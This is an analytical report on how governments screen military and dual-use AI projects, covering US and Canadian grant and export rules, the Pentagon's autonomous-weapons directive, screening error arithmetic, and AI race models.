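Suppose a company of 12 engineers is making software that finds armoured vehicles in thermal video from a small drone. It starts with someone else's published vision model and trains it further on four rented H100s over two days. Using Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, that takes at most about 7 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. The engineers can do this work even though none of them belongs to the small group of people who can train a frontier model.

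The approach is also well established, since engineers have trained programs to recognise objects for years. A screener needs to know whether the company has thousands of labelled thermal images of military vehicles, whether it has flown the software on a real drone, and how the software performed over terrain that was not in its training data. Access to a military matters because a military is the most likely source of the images and the test range. A promotional video is weak evidence because the company chose which footage to show.

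A screener worried about harm should ask whether the company can make software that a commander would be willing to use, which is a lower standard than making software that works well. Imagine that its software correctly finds 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles but also marks two of every 1,000 civilian cars as military. In a town with 50,000 cars, it would mark 100 of them. A worse version would mark more, and an army in a hurry might use it anyway.

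### A general strategic system

Suppose a government laboratory says it is building a system to plan campaigns, run cyber operations and advise on nuclear strategy. It has 60 researchers, 16 H100s and an unusual approach inspired by the brain. Experts disagree about whether the approach could work. Training a rival to GPT-4 by ordinary methods would take the laboratory's chips about 40 years. A screener can rank the project low, while accepting a small chance that the experts who believe in the approach are right.

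If the same laboratory gained access to 20,000 H100s, it could, on the same optimistic assumptions, reach the European threshold in under six days and match the training compute of Grok-3 in about nine months. The chips would cost about $625 million at 2025 prices, but the laboratory might not have to buy them, and its staff and published research could look the same as before. The screener would then want to know whether anyone there had managed a large training run, because having chips does not make a group competent to use them. Recruits from a frontier company would be a much stronger sign of that competence than another paper about the brain.

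The laboratory could also adapt a published model instead of pursuing its own approach. This would require far less compute and fewer rare skills. It would also let outsiders test much of the result, because they could download the same model and measure how well it makes plans or attacks a practice network. They could not see what the laboratory had added with secret data and further training, so their results would apply only to the model it started with.

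## How do official rules decide which projects get scrutiny?

Officials who approve grants and exports mostly check names against lists, and seldom test a model or count a laboratory's chips. Research funders in the United States and Canada ask whom an applicant works with, and export officials ask who will use a product. A system's function becomes the main question only once a military wants to build a weapon.

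### The Pentagon's matrix for research grants

In March the Department of War (2026) issued a new decision matrix for proposals in fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The department's agencies had to apply the matrix by 8 May, according to the University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix*.

The review begins after an agency has chosen a proposal for a possible award. Officials check four things about the principal investigator and other key people, using sources such as their disclosures, CVs, publications and social media posts.

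| What officials check | What rules out an award | What calls for mitigation, if it happened in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign talent programmes | Taking part now in a "malign" programme | Having taken part, or having a co-author who does |
| Funding | Nothing under this heading | Money from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or from certain other foreign entities |
| Patents | Nothing under this heading | Patenting US-funded work in one of those countries before the United States, or sharing a patent with someone at a listed organisation |
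| Entity lists | Doing the research with a listed organisation or its staff | A past affiliation with a listed organisation, or a co-author who has one |

A malign talent programme rewards researchers for actions such as handing over intellectual property without permission, recruiting colleagues or concealing their ties to the programme. Its sponsor must also be in one of the four countries or on a Pentagon list. The matrix names 13 entity lists, including three maintained by Commerce, two by the Treasury and two by the Department of War.

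When a finding calls for mitigation, programme staff decide case by case what to require. Joint papers alone cannot disqualify a proposal. An assistant secretary can waive Congress's ban on universities' work with certain foreign institutions if doing so would serve national security.

Officials use the lists as they stand on the day of the review. A researcher may need mitigation for a paper published four years ago because a co-author's university was added to a list last month.

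The matrix has no question about what the research could do. The department often hopes for military uses of the research it pays for, as critics of its basic research grants complain, but it wants to keep the results from foreign militaries. Its officials therefore look for foreign money and foreign military access, and do not ask whether the American military might build something dangerous with the same results.

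### The National Science Foundation's process, and its planned ban

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across the sciences, designed a process that does consider the technology. NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) describes a decision tree with three branches. Analysts in the agency's research security office check whether senior researchers have current posts with, or support from, organisations of concern, and look for ties that a researcher failed to disclose. A review team of five or six people then considers those findings and assesses whether the research itself has foreseeable national security uses.

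The team is made up of NSF staff, and security experts from other agencies advise it when needed. If the team finds enough risk, NSF negotiates a plan with the university. Rebecca Keiser, the agency's research security chief, said NSF could explain its worries to the researchers, get them to give up a source of funding, or ask for more frequent reports in case the work drifts towards something sensitive (Zhang, 2024, *Getting to 'Yes'*).

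This takes a lot of staff time. NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds more than 11,000, and Keiser said her office was "very nervous" about reviewing all of them this way. NSF started in the 2025 fiscal year with quantum research, where some dangers are easy to name, such as a computer that breaks standard encryption. It planned to add AI and other fields later.

Congress had asked for a simple list of research areas with security implications. NSF advised against it after consulting JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on sensitive matters. JASON thought a list might restrict researchers too much or overlook less obvious risks. But Kelvin Droegemeier, a former White House science official, told Keiser that applicants would probably word their proposals to avoid case-by-case review. The worrying part of a project might then appear only in its annual reports,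 which get less scrutiny.

In July 2026 NSF announced a stricter rule, the *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, which says that mitigation is not enough when a partner is on a US restricted list. Senior researchers on a grant could not collaborate with a listed organisation on that project, hold a post there or take its money. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, describes this as a move away from weighing security risks against the benefits of collaboration.

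The ban is not yet in force. In November, NSF dropped a separate plan to follow the White House budget office's proposed grant rules (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). It kept a weaker set of proposals that still includes limits on foreign partnerships. On 4 December, research organisations were asking for changes to those limits (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*). A Senate bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would extend the ban to all federally funded research.

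The Energy Department's laboratories still look first at the research itself, using a matrix to rate how sensitive an area of unclassified work is before anyone decides who may have access, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

### Canada's two questions

Canada adopted the kind of list that JASON warned against, but combined it with a list of organisations. Since May 2024, its federal research councils have refused university grants for projects that would advance a sensitive technology if anyone working on them has a tie to a named military or security-linked institution. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023) stresses that sensitive research is not a concern on its own. The named institutions are in China, Iran and Russia, according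 to Academica's *Canada releases list of foreign organizations banned from federally-funded research partnerships*.

Applicants answer the technology question themselves. They need to say yes only if they expect to advance a listed technology, not merely use it. In an example from the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a sociologist who uses AI to sort survey data has nothing to declare. If the sociologist unexpectedly improves the AI during the project, they must tell the funder.

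When the answer is yes, every researcher listed in the application must attest that they have no current job, appointment, funding or other support from a named institution. Students and staff who join later must meet the same condition but do not have to sign anything. Past ties do not count, so someone who left a Chinese military university last week is eligible if they have no obligation to return.

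Funders check a small random sample of grants twice a year, mostly after the money has gone out. They send the attestations to Public Safety Canada, the security ministry, along with each project's title and public abstract. This information is enough to look up a researcher's employer, but it would seldom show what the project really involves.

### Export controls and the lists behind them

Export controls apply when goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, even within a university laboratory. The regulations do not cover published research.

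Some products need an export licence no matter who buys them. Military end-use controls extend the requirement to many ordinary products when the exporter knows they are meant for a military use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia. A military use can be building the product into a weapon, or anything that supports the development, production, operation or repair of military items. A military user can be an army, a national police force, an intelligence agency or a private company that supports military uses. An exporter who is aware of a high probability that a product is meant for such a use or user counts as knowing, so ignoring warning signs is risky.

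The exporter has to make the first judgement, and the government publishes lists that make some cases easier to judge. The legal tests for inclusion differ considerably between lists.

| List | Who decides | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, by majority vote | Reasonable cause to believe that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so |
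| Military End-User List | The same committee | The organisation is a military user in one of the countries that the rule covers |
| Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies | The Department of War | The company operates in the United States, directly or indirectly, and either belongs to or acts for China's military or contributes to its defence industry through "military-civil fusion" |

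The Entity List has the broadest of these tests. The committee needs "specific and articulable facts", but it can act on a risk of future conduct and need not show a link to an army. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, the AI developer now called Z.ai, saying that the company's research was helping to modernise China's military. Listing restricts what a company can buy from the United States but does not close it down, and Z.ai has since led other open-weight developers in cybersecurity.

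The test in Section 1260H is narrower on paper, and companies have challenged it in court. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from listing the phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier version of the law. The Pentagon had relied partly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI, which many phone makers could match. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case in September 2025. The judge rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments but accepted that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, partly because its drones had substantial military uses. A civilian company can therefore meet the test because its products have military uses, even if it does not want armies to buy them.

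Research funders now use these lists for a purpose they were not designed for. The University of California, San Francisco reminds its researchers that the lists are based on different laws and carry different restrictions. 胡 (2026) objects on the same grounds in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, arguing that export law does not restrict published research and that the Section 1260H list, which includes Baidu and the car maker BYD, only kept companies out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

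That is a fair description of the original laws, but funders can set stricter conditions on their own money. In practice, a grant officer may learn little about the proposed research from finding an organisation's name on a list, because organisations are listed for different reasons. One is listed for buying chips for the Chinese navy and another for helping to police Xinjiang.

### Reviews of the weapons themselves

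Defense Department Directive 3000.09 applies once the US military wants an autonomous weapon. The department published the current version in January 2023. The directive is internal policy, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

The 2023 text requires senior approval at two points. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon goes into service, the same approval is required again, but with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

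Reviewers must be satisfied that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also consider whether the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, whether it will stop or request instructions if it can't, and whether engineers have tested it under realistic conditions. These criteria don't require a person to approve each attack.

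Weapons exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for AI, because software may find and rank all the targets before an operator selects one.

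Lawyers review new weapons separately. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would forbid using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but conducts similar reviews under its own policy. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects.

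These questions suit a new artillery shell, which behaves much the same for decades, better than they suit a targeting program, which may behave differently after its next round of training. Approval of one version of the program is therefore weak evidence about another. Few states are known to conduct such reviews systematically, and they rarely publish the results.

### One drone swarm under three procedures

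Suppose a university group of eight people is training 40 small drones to search a disaster area together. It publishes its code and works with a control-engineering laboratory at a Chinese university that both the American and Canadian governments have listed. The table shows what would happen if the group applied to the Pentagon, if it applied to a Canadian research council, and if someone reviewed its project under Directive 3000.09.

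| Procedure | With the listed partner | After dropping the partner | With an unlisted Chinese partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War matrix | No award | Award possible, with mitigation for recent joint papers | Award possible, with mitigation if the group has taken Chinese money |
| Canada's policy | No grant, if the project advances a listed technology | Eligible as soon as the tie ends | Eligible |
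| Directive 3000.09 | No review | No review | No review |

The Pentagon's reviewers object to the partner but would probably consider the swarm the strongest part of the proposal. Canada's reviewers are concerned with both the partner and the swarm. Under Canada's rules, the partner's affiliation would not matter if the group bought finished swarm software to count caribou, because the project would only be using the technology, not developing it.

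Directive 3000.09 does not apply because the group is not building a weapon. If an American contractor takes the published code in the project's third year, adds explosives and lets the drones choose their own targets, the senior officials must review the weapon. The Chinese laboratory is irrelevant to their decision. If an operator selects each target instead, the weapon needs no senior review, although nearly all the software is the same.

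The Chinese laboratory could also download the code and pass it to the PLA. No American or Canadian official would review that weapon at any stage. The funders would have kept the group's unpublished know-how, which may have some value, from the laboratory, but not the finished program.

Unlisted partners are more troubling for a screener, because an unlisted university may well have laboratories that work for the military. According to 丁香园's *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), an article on a Chinese medical news platform, Beihang University has been on the Entity List since 2001. Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities did not appear on the relevant US lists under their own names in July 2026. A drone group could satisfy every rule by deliberately choosing an unlisted partner, without reducing the risk of military use.

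### The cost of flagging the wrong people

Most projects that these checks flag are probably harmless. Keiser said in 2024 that when NSF staff raised a concern, her office could usually assure them that it was not an issue or that fuller disclosure would fix it. A criminal investigation can end a researcher's career, but resolving a concern this way takes only a few emails.

The US Justice Department's China Initiative ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It began as a campaign against economic espionage, but prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese ties on grant applications and other forms. In December 2021 Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao published a database in *MIT Technology Review* of the 77 cases they had found, with 148 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic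 Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted.

The conviction rate makes the initiative look somewhat worse than it was, because some defendants were in China and never stood trial. The cases against academics are better evidence of how well it worked. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. Others were guilty, including the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, but a jury convicted him of lying about his Chinese funding, not of passing on military secrets.

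The fear spread well beyond the defendants. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. Of these, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group helped run the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. But even if the true shares were half as large, a few dozen prosecutions would have led thousands of researchers to change their plans.

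Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on scientists' papers to track where they worked. About 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2010, and about 2,600 in 2021. The initiative cannot explain all of that increase, which began before 2018. China was offering better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted many careers.

Screeners also have a selfish reason to care about this. Scientists who avoid federal grants stop filling in the disclosure forms the government relies on, so screeners lose track of them. Some take their expertise to the country the government was worried about. The best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech whom American officials accused of communist sympathies in 1950. They held him for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles.

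### The security case

Defenders of strict screening can point to a deliberate Chinese effort to learn from foreign universities. In *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018), Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad since 2007. Some hid their employer by naming institutes that did not exist, so a university that relied on their CVs could not have known they worked for the PLA.

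Such ties have continued despite the rules. In September 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that about 1,400 recent papers acknowledged Pentagon funding and had co-authors in China. More than half involved institutions in China's defence research sector. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called NSF's planned ban "commendable and commonsense", as Quaggin reports.

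These figures measure contact, not military gain. A joint paper on a new alloy may help China's navy, help the US Navy more, or help neither. Stronger evidence comes from scientists who moved. Strider Technologies, an American company, reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists had returned to China after working at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Some went on to help develop warheads that penetrate deep underground, hypersonic missiles, quieter submarines and drones. Strider has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells screening services, but it named people and programmes that others could check.

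Even this evidence only partly supports the current rules. The scientists took their skills home with them, which a ban on joint projects with listed universities would not have prevented. The evidence does support checking who gets access to sensitive laboratories, as the Energy Department does. It also shows that such losses can take decades to become visible, so the lack of proven harm from today's AI collaborations is not very reassuring.

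People also disagree about whether separation works. 胡's commentary cites a report by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, which found that joint US-Chinese papers fell by 20 per cent between 2017 and 2024 while Chinese science kept advancing. Separation could still have slowed China's progress in particular military fields, where outsiders can measure very little.

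### Should officials control projects or uses?

The funders and export officials scrutinize projects long before a weapon exists, while reviewers under Directive 3000.09 examine a weapon and how it will work. Some researchers want future AI rules to take the directive's approach. A 2025 proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues would define AI-enabled lethal autonomous weapons by the role machine learning plays in targeting and in decisions to use lethal force.

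Their case rests on the overlap between civilian and military AI. The same method can coordinate drones in a forest fire or in an attack, so any rule strict enough to stop the attack at the research stage will also hinder the firefighters. A rule about function would not restrict the university group or the fire service until somebody connects the method to lethal force. Officials would then judge that connection, which is what worries them, rather than a co-author's employer.

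Their definition would also cover programs that recommend targets for an officer to approve, which Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review. Including them seems more realistic in a war where officers have seconds to consider each recommendation.

The argument for acting on projects is that governments may have no other chance to act. A rule about function binds a military only if it agrees to follow the rule and lets somebody check. The PLA will not submit its targeting software to an American review board, and foreign governments can't see inside that software. But they can see a purchase of chips, a visiting researcher or a joint grant, and they can refuse it. Waiting is also riskier with software than with tanks, because a government can stop delivering tanks but can't recall a program that thousands of people have copied.

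This is a good argument for controlling things that a foreign project needs and cannot easily get elsewhere, such as advanced chips or unpublished methods. It is a much weaker defence of screening by affiliation, since the group's published code reaches the listed laboratory anyway. It also does not address dangers at home, because American officials who check only for Chinese partners will pass an American swarm project regardless of how the Pentagon later uses it.

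Rules based on function also have a timing problem, because a system's function can change after officials decide whether to review it. An engineer can turn a program that recommends targets into one that attacks them by removing the step where an officer approves. That might take an afternoon, and the weapon would look the same from outside. The change would make a previously exempt weapon subject to review under Directive 3000.09, but the review would depend on somebody reporting the change. Under the broader definition, the program would already have been subject to review, so officials would at least know which software to check again.

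## What happens to the screen when many projects run at once?

Official reviewers usually examine one application or one weapon at a time. A screener has to cover a whole field, where errors add up over hundreds of projects even if the error rate is small. The projects also affect one another, because their developers compete, share methods and build on each other's work.

### How many military AI projects are there?

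Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how many military AI projects exist, and the governments may not know either. The Pentagon published its first inventory of AI projects in April 2021, and C4ISRNET's *Hundreds of AI projects underway as Defense Department eyes future combat* (2022) put the number in the hundreds. Research made up much of the portfolio, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022), and officials were still refining how they counted projects. Congress's auditor, GAO (2022), told the Pentagon to plan its inventory process better, and omitted details the Pentagon considered sensitive from the public version of its report.

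No newer American total seems to be public, and the recent figures measure other things. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported that almost 1.7 million people had used the Pentagon's AI platform by July, but that is a count of users on a single platform. The 2,857 Chinese contract notices from 2023 and 2024 are for purchases, and one project may involve several. Any count also leaves out secret work and projects too new for outsiders to see, like the six or so that the 2020 survey of AGI projects probably missed.

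Counts can also rise because people report more. FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether US agencies' lists of AI uses had grown because of better reporting or new uses. She said it was "probably both and also NASA", whose list had grown unusually fast.

Official priorities cannot reliably replace a count. In February a congressional audit found that the Pentagon's technology chief had little guarantee that the research the armed services fund themselves matched his priorities, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026).

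### Screening 1,000 projects

A screener without real figures can still use invented ones to work out how errors add up. Suppose 10 of 1,000 projects are dangerous, and the screen catches 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and correctly clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones. The error rates in the calculations that follow from these figures are also invented.

On average, the screen flags nine dangerous projects and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones:

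Share of flags that are right = 9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

About 17 of every 20 close examinations would therefore find nothing dangerous. That share depends heavily on the base rate. If only one of the 1,000 projects were dangerous, fewer than 2 per cent of flags would be correct, and if 100 were dangerous, two thirds would be. To judge how much to trust a flag, a screener needs to know how common dangerous projects are as well as how accurate the screen is.

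The screen also misses one dangerous project on average. If it judges each project independently, the chance that it misses at least one is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

When a project passes the screen, the chance that it is dangerous falls from one in 100 to about one in 940. But a government that wants to catch every dangerous project still has a roughly two in three chance of missing at least one. If the field doubles to 2,000 projects, 20 of them dangerous, the share of flags that are correct stays at 15 per cent, but the chance of at least one miss rises to 88 per cent. Even with only 10 dangerous projects, the screen would have to catch about 99 per cent of dangerous projects to bring that chance down to 10 per cent.

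### Combining the three criteria

Suppose the screener uses funding, military access and conceptual capability as separate tests. Each picks out 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 30 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The results depend on how many tests a project must meet before the screener flags it.

| Rule for flagging a project | Dangerous projects flagged, of 10 | Harmless projects flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that are right | Chance of at least one miss |
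|---|---|---|---|---|
| It meets all three criteria | 7.3 | 27 | 21% | 96% |
| It meets at least two | 9.7 | 214 | 4% | 25% |
| It meets at least one | 9.99 | 650 | 1.5% | 1% |
| Any of these rules, if the three criteria always agree | 9 | 297 | 3% | 65% |

Requiring all three criteria leaves only 34 projects to examine, but a dangerous project is missed if any one criterion fails to flag it, and at least one dangerous project almost certainly will be missed. Accepting any one criterion catches nearly all dangerous projects but flags two thirds of the field. Screening the 2020 list of AGI projects by size and military connections involved the same trade-off.

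### When errors go together

The three criteria are unlikely to be independent. Money buys the researchers and chips that make a project capable, so a project that looks poor will often look incapable too. In the extreme case, shown in the table's last row, all three criteria give the same result for every project, so the screener has in effect one test. Treating any one criterion as sufficient then no longer gives much protection, because the chance of a miss rises from 1 per cent to 65 per cent.

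A screener can also make the same error on many projects. Suppose all 10 dangerous projects adapt the same open-weight model through small contractors, and the screener catches all of them if it knows to look for this and none if it doesn't. With a 90 per cent catch rate, there is a 90 per cent chance of catching all 10 and a 10 per cent chance of missing all 10. The average number missed is still one, and the chance of missing at least one is 10 per cent, down from 65 per cent when errors are independent. But the chance of missing all 10 rises from one in 10 billion to one in 10, which is probably worse for a government that could cope with one surprise but not with 10.

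Some dependence of this kind is likely in practice. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that many of their 72 projects shared staff or parent organisations, or collaborated with one another. A screener who misjudges one project may well misjudge related projects for the same reason. But the links also show a screener who discovers one dangerous project where to look next.

### Ranking projects instead of cutting them off

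A screener may not have the staff to examine every project that a rule flags. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026. That office has a different job, but a screening team could easily be as small. If one person needs two weeks for a close examination, three people can do about 75 a year. If the rule flagged every project that met any one criterion, they would have nearly nine years of work.

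The team could instead rank the projects by how many criteria each meets and start at the top. With the same independent criteria, about one in five projects that meet all three would be dangerous, compared with one in 78 that meet exactly two and about one in 1,600 that meet only one. In a year, the team could examine the whole top group and 41 projects from the next, and would find about eight of the 10 dangerous projects.

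Ranking lets the team do the most productive work first without having to declare the rest safe, though the risk of a miss would still be over 90 per cent after that year. The team can also move a project up the list if its failure would do exceptional harm. A project connected to nuclear early warning might come ahead of a more suspicious one that makes small drones.

Random checks on low-ranked projects would show little about whether the ranking works. The 776 projects that meet at most one criterion would contain only 0.28 dangerous ones on average. A team that checked 100 of them at random would have about a one in 28 chance of finding a dangerous project, so finding none would be almost no evidence that the ranking was sound.

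### How soon could a second project follow the first?

The first success may show a screener what a dangerous system looks like, so the time before the next one matters. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams whose dates of success fall randomly over one year, and put the median gap between the first two successes at around eight hours. If each team is equally likely to succeed at any moment in the year, the gap for n teams is:

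Mean gap = 1 year ÷ (n + 1)

Median gap = 1 year × (1 − 2^(−1/n))

With 1,000 teams, the mean gap is 8.8 hours and the median is about 6.1 hours. Both are far too short for a two-week examination, so the screener would already have to know about the second team.

However, Turchin and Denkenberger note that most AI teams work on narrow AI, which does one kind of task, not on AGI. If only the five laboratories with the most computing power were competing to build AGI, the same formulas would give a mean gap of 61 days and a median of 47. That would be enough time for a screener to act if the first success were public.

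Real teams would succeed at unevenly spaced dates, because they differ greatly in resources and learn from each other. Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that when everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader. A method that lets one team succeed may then let several succeed within days. Similar clustering happened long before AI, as in 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed rival patent papers for the telephone within about two hours of each other.

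One team's success may also cause another to speed up. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that if a team learned that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself, it might rush to start its own, even if it was not ready. But a developer with a secret method or far more chips could stay ahead for months, so the eight-hour figure could be too low or too high. A screener who learns of one success should immediately recheck teams with similar methods and computing power, instead of working through the list in its old order.

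### Can competition make each project more dangerous?

The calculations so far treat the number of dangerous projects as fixed. Competition might increase it, because developers who fear losing may neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. The model covers danger from accidents but not from deliberate misuse.

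In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than lowering safety does.

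Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses the best level of safety for itself, given what the others choose. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the result is:

Risk of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n

More teams raise the risk because a team's carelessness harms it only if it wins. Each of two equal teams wins half the time, while each of five wins a fifth of the time. Adding teams therefore reduces the expected harm to a team from its own carelessness, but the advantage it gains by giving up a little safety stays the same. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

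The effect of extra teams also depends on what the teams know. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with enmity set to 0.5.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (μ = 1), 2 teams | Skill matters little, 5 teams | Skill matters a lot (μ = 6), 2 teams | Skill matters a lot, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
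| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When everyone's capability is public, more teams make the race more dangerous, because the strongest team sacrifices safety only if the runner-up is close behind, which is usually true in a larger field.

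This creates a problem for screeners, because publishing a ranking of projects would show every team how capable its rivals are. In the table, this knowledge raises the risk for five teams from 0.5 per cent to 19 per cent when skill matters a lot, but lowers it slightly when skill matters little.

Later models disagree about whether such information is harmful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, object to Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states racing for a military technology, the weaker state can win by luck. Unless small leads decide the race, public information is then less risky than private information, because some states discover that they are far apart and compete less hard.

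*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two racing firms that can watch each other and stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until a disaster happens. But finding out faster can do harm when the firms only partly trust each other, because each may wait for the other to stop first.

The models' results are more consistent on the number of competitors than on information. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that adding laboratories gives each one a stronger reason to hurry, and that total risk rises in the cases he calculates. In his main example, three competing laboratories finish the last stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit. The inputs come from a scenario, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

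Gan and Bostrom disagree about what happens when developers share their methods. Bostrom expects sharing to tighten the race, since a leader who paused to work on safety would lose the lead. Gan concludes that in an ideal case, where every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, they would all slow down because nobody could get ahead. He accepts that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, so Bostrom's worry seems closer to present conditions.

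Bostrom also points out that a large enough pool of developers near the frontier will probably include one willing to go ahead without proper safeguards. If each developer independently had a 10 per cent chance of being that careless, the chance of at least one careless developer would be 41 per cent in a group of five and 88 per cent in a group of 20.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, without knowing which round would be the last. Falling behind led them to take risks, but a short game is weak evidence about governments. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of rival states, suggests that a state that is behind will often hold back a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivalry is only moderately hostile.

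A screener can reasonably expect a crowded, hostile race to contain more dangerous projects, and should watch the runners-up as well as the leader. The screen may also become less effective, since racing is likely to promote secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

### Dangerous systems made from harmless projects

Suppose one company makes software that counts deer from the air, another coordinates drones at forest fires, and a university group helps robots navigate mines without satellite signals. A third company then combines all three technologies into a drone swarm that finds and attacks soldiers. None of the three earlier projects was dangerous, so clearing them would not be an error. At the 5 per cent false positive rate used earlier, the screen would have an 86 per cent chance of flagging none of them.

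A screener can more practically look for organisations that combine projects, such as defence contractors that buy software from many suppliers, and examine what they are building. The screener cannot check every combination, because a field of 1,000 projects contains 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible groups of three.

Armed forces combine functions into single systems. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes the US military's AI chief as saying that the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military had used to analyse data. Those systems were already military, but a screener who judged each one separately would have learned little about what someone could do with all of them together.

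Assembly is difficult, however. C4ISRNET reported that the auditors had warned it would be hard to integrate AI into weapons and networks not designed for it. Officials at military laboratories also expected trouble getting AI from the laboratory to its users. The fourth company would need engineers who could make the three products work together and a place to test the result.

Ideas can be combined in the same way as products, and Bostrom offers a simple model of how this helps small groups. Suppose a system requires three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding any particular one within some period. A team of 20 similar researchers would have an 86 per cent chance of finding each idea, and would find all three about 65 per cent of the time. The lone researcher would find all three less than once in 1,000 attempts. If other people publish two of the ideas,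 the lone researcher needs only the third, and the chance of success rises to 9.5 per cent, more than 100 times what it was.

These percentages are also invented, and the lone researcher would still need enough computing power to use the ideas. But the example shows how a small project's conceptual capability can improve enormously without any change inside the project. A screener who ranks such a project low should look at it again after an important publication in its field.

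### Projects that change after they pass

A screen describes a project only as it stood on the day of the check. At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on its AI platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Their developers already had agreements with the Pentagon, but a list of the platform's models from the day before would have been out of date.

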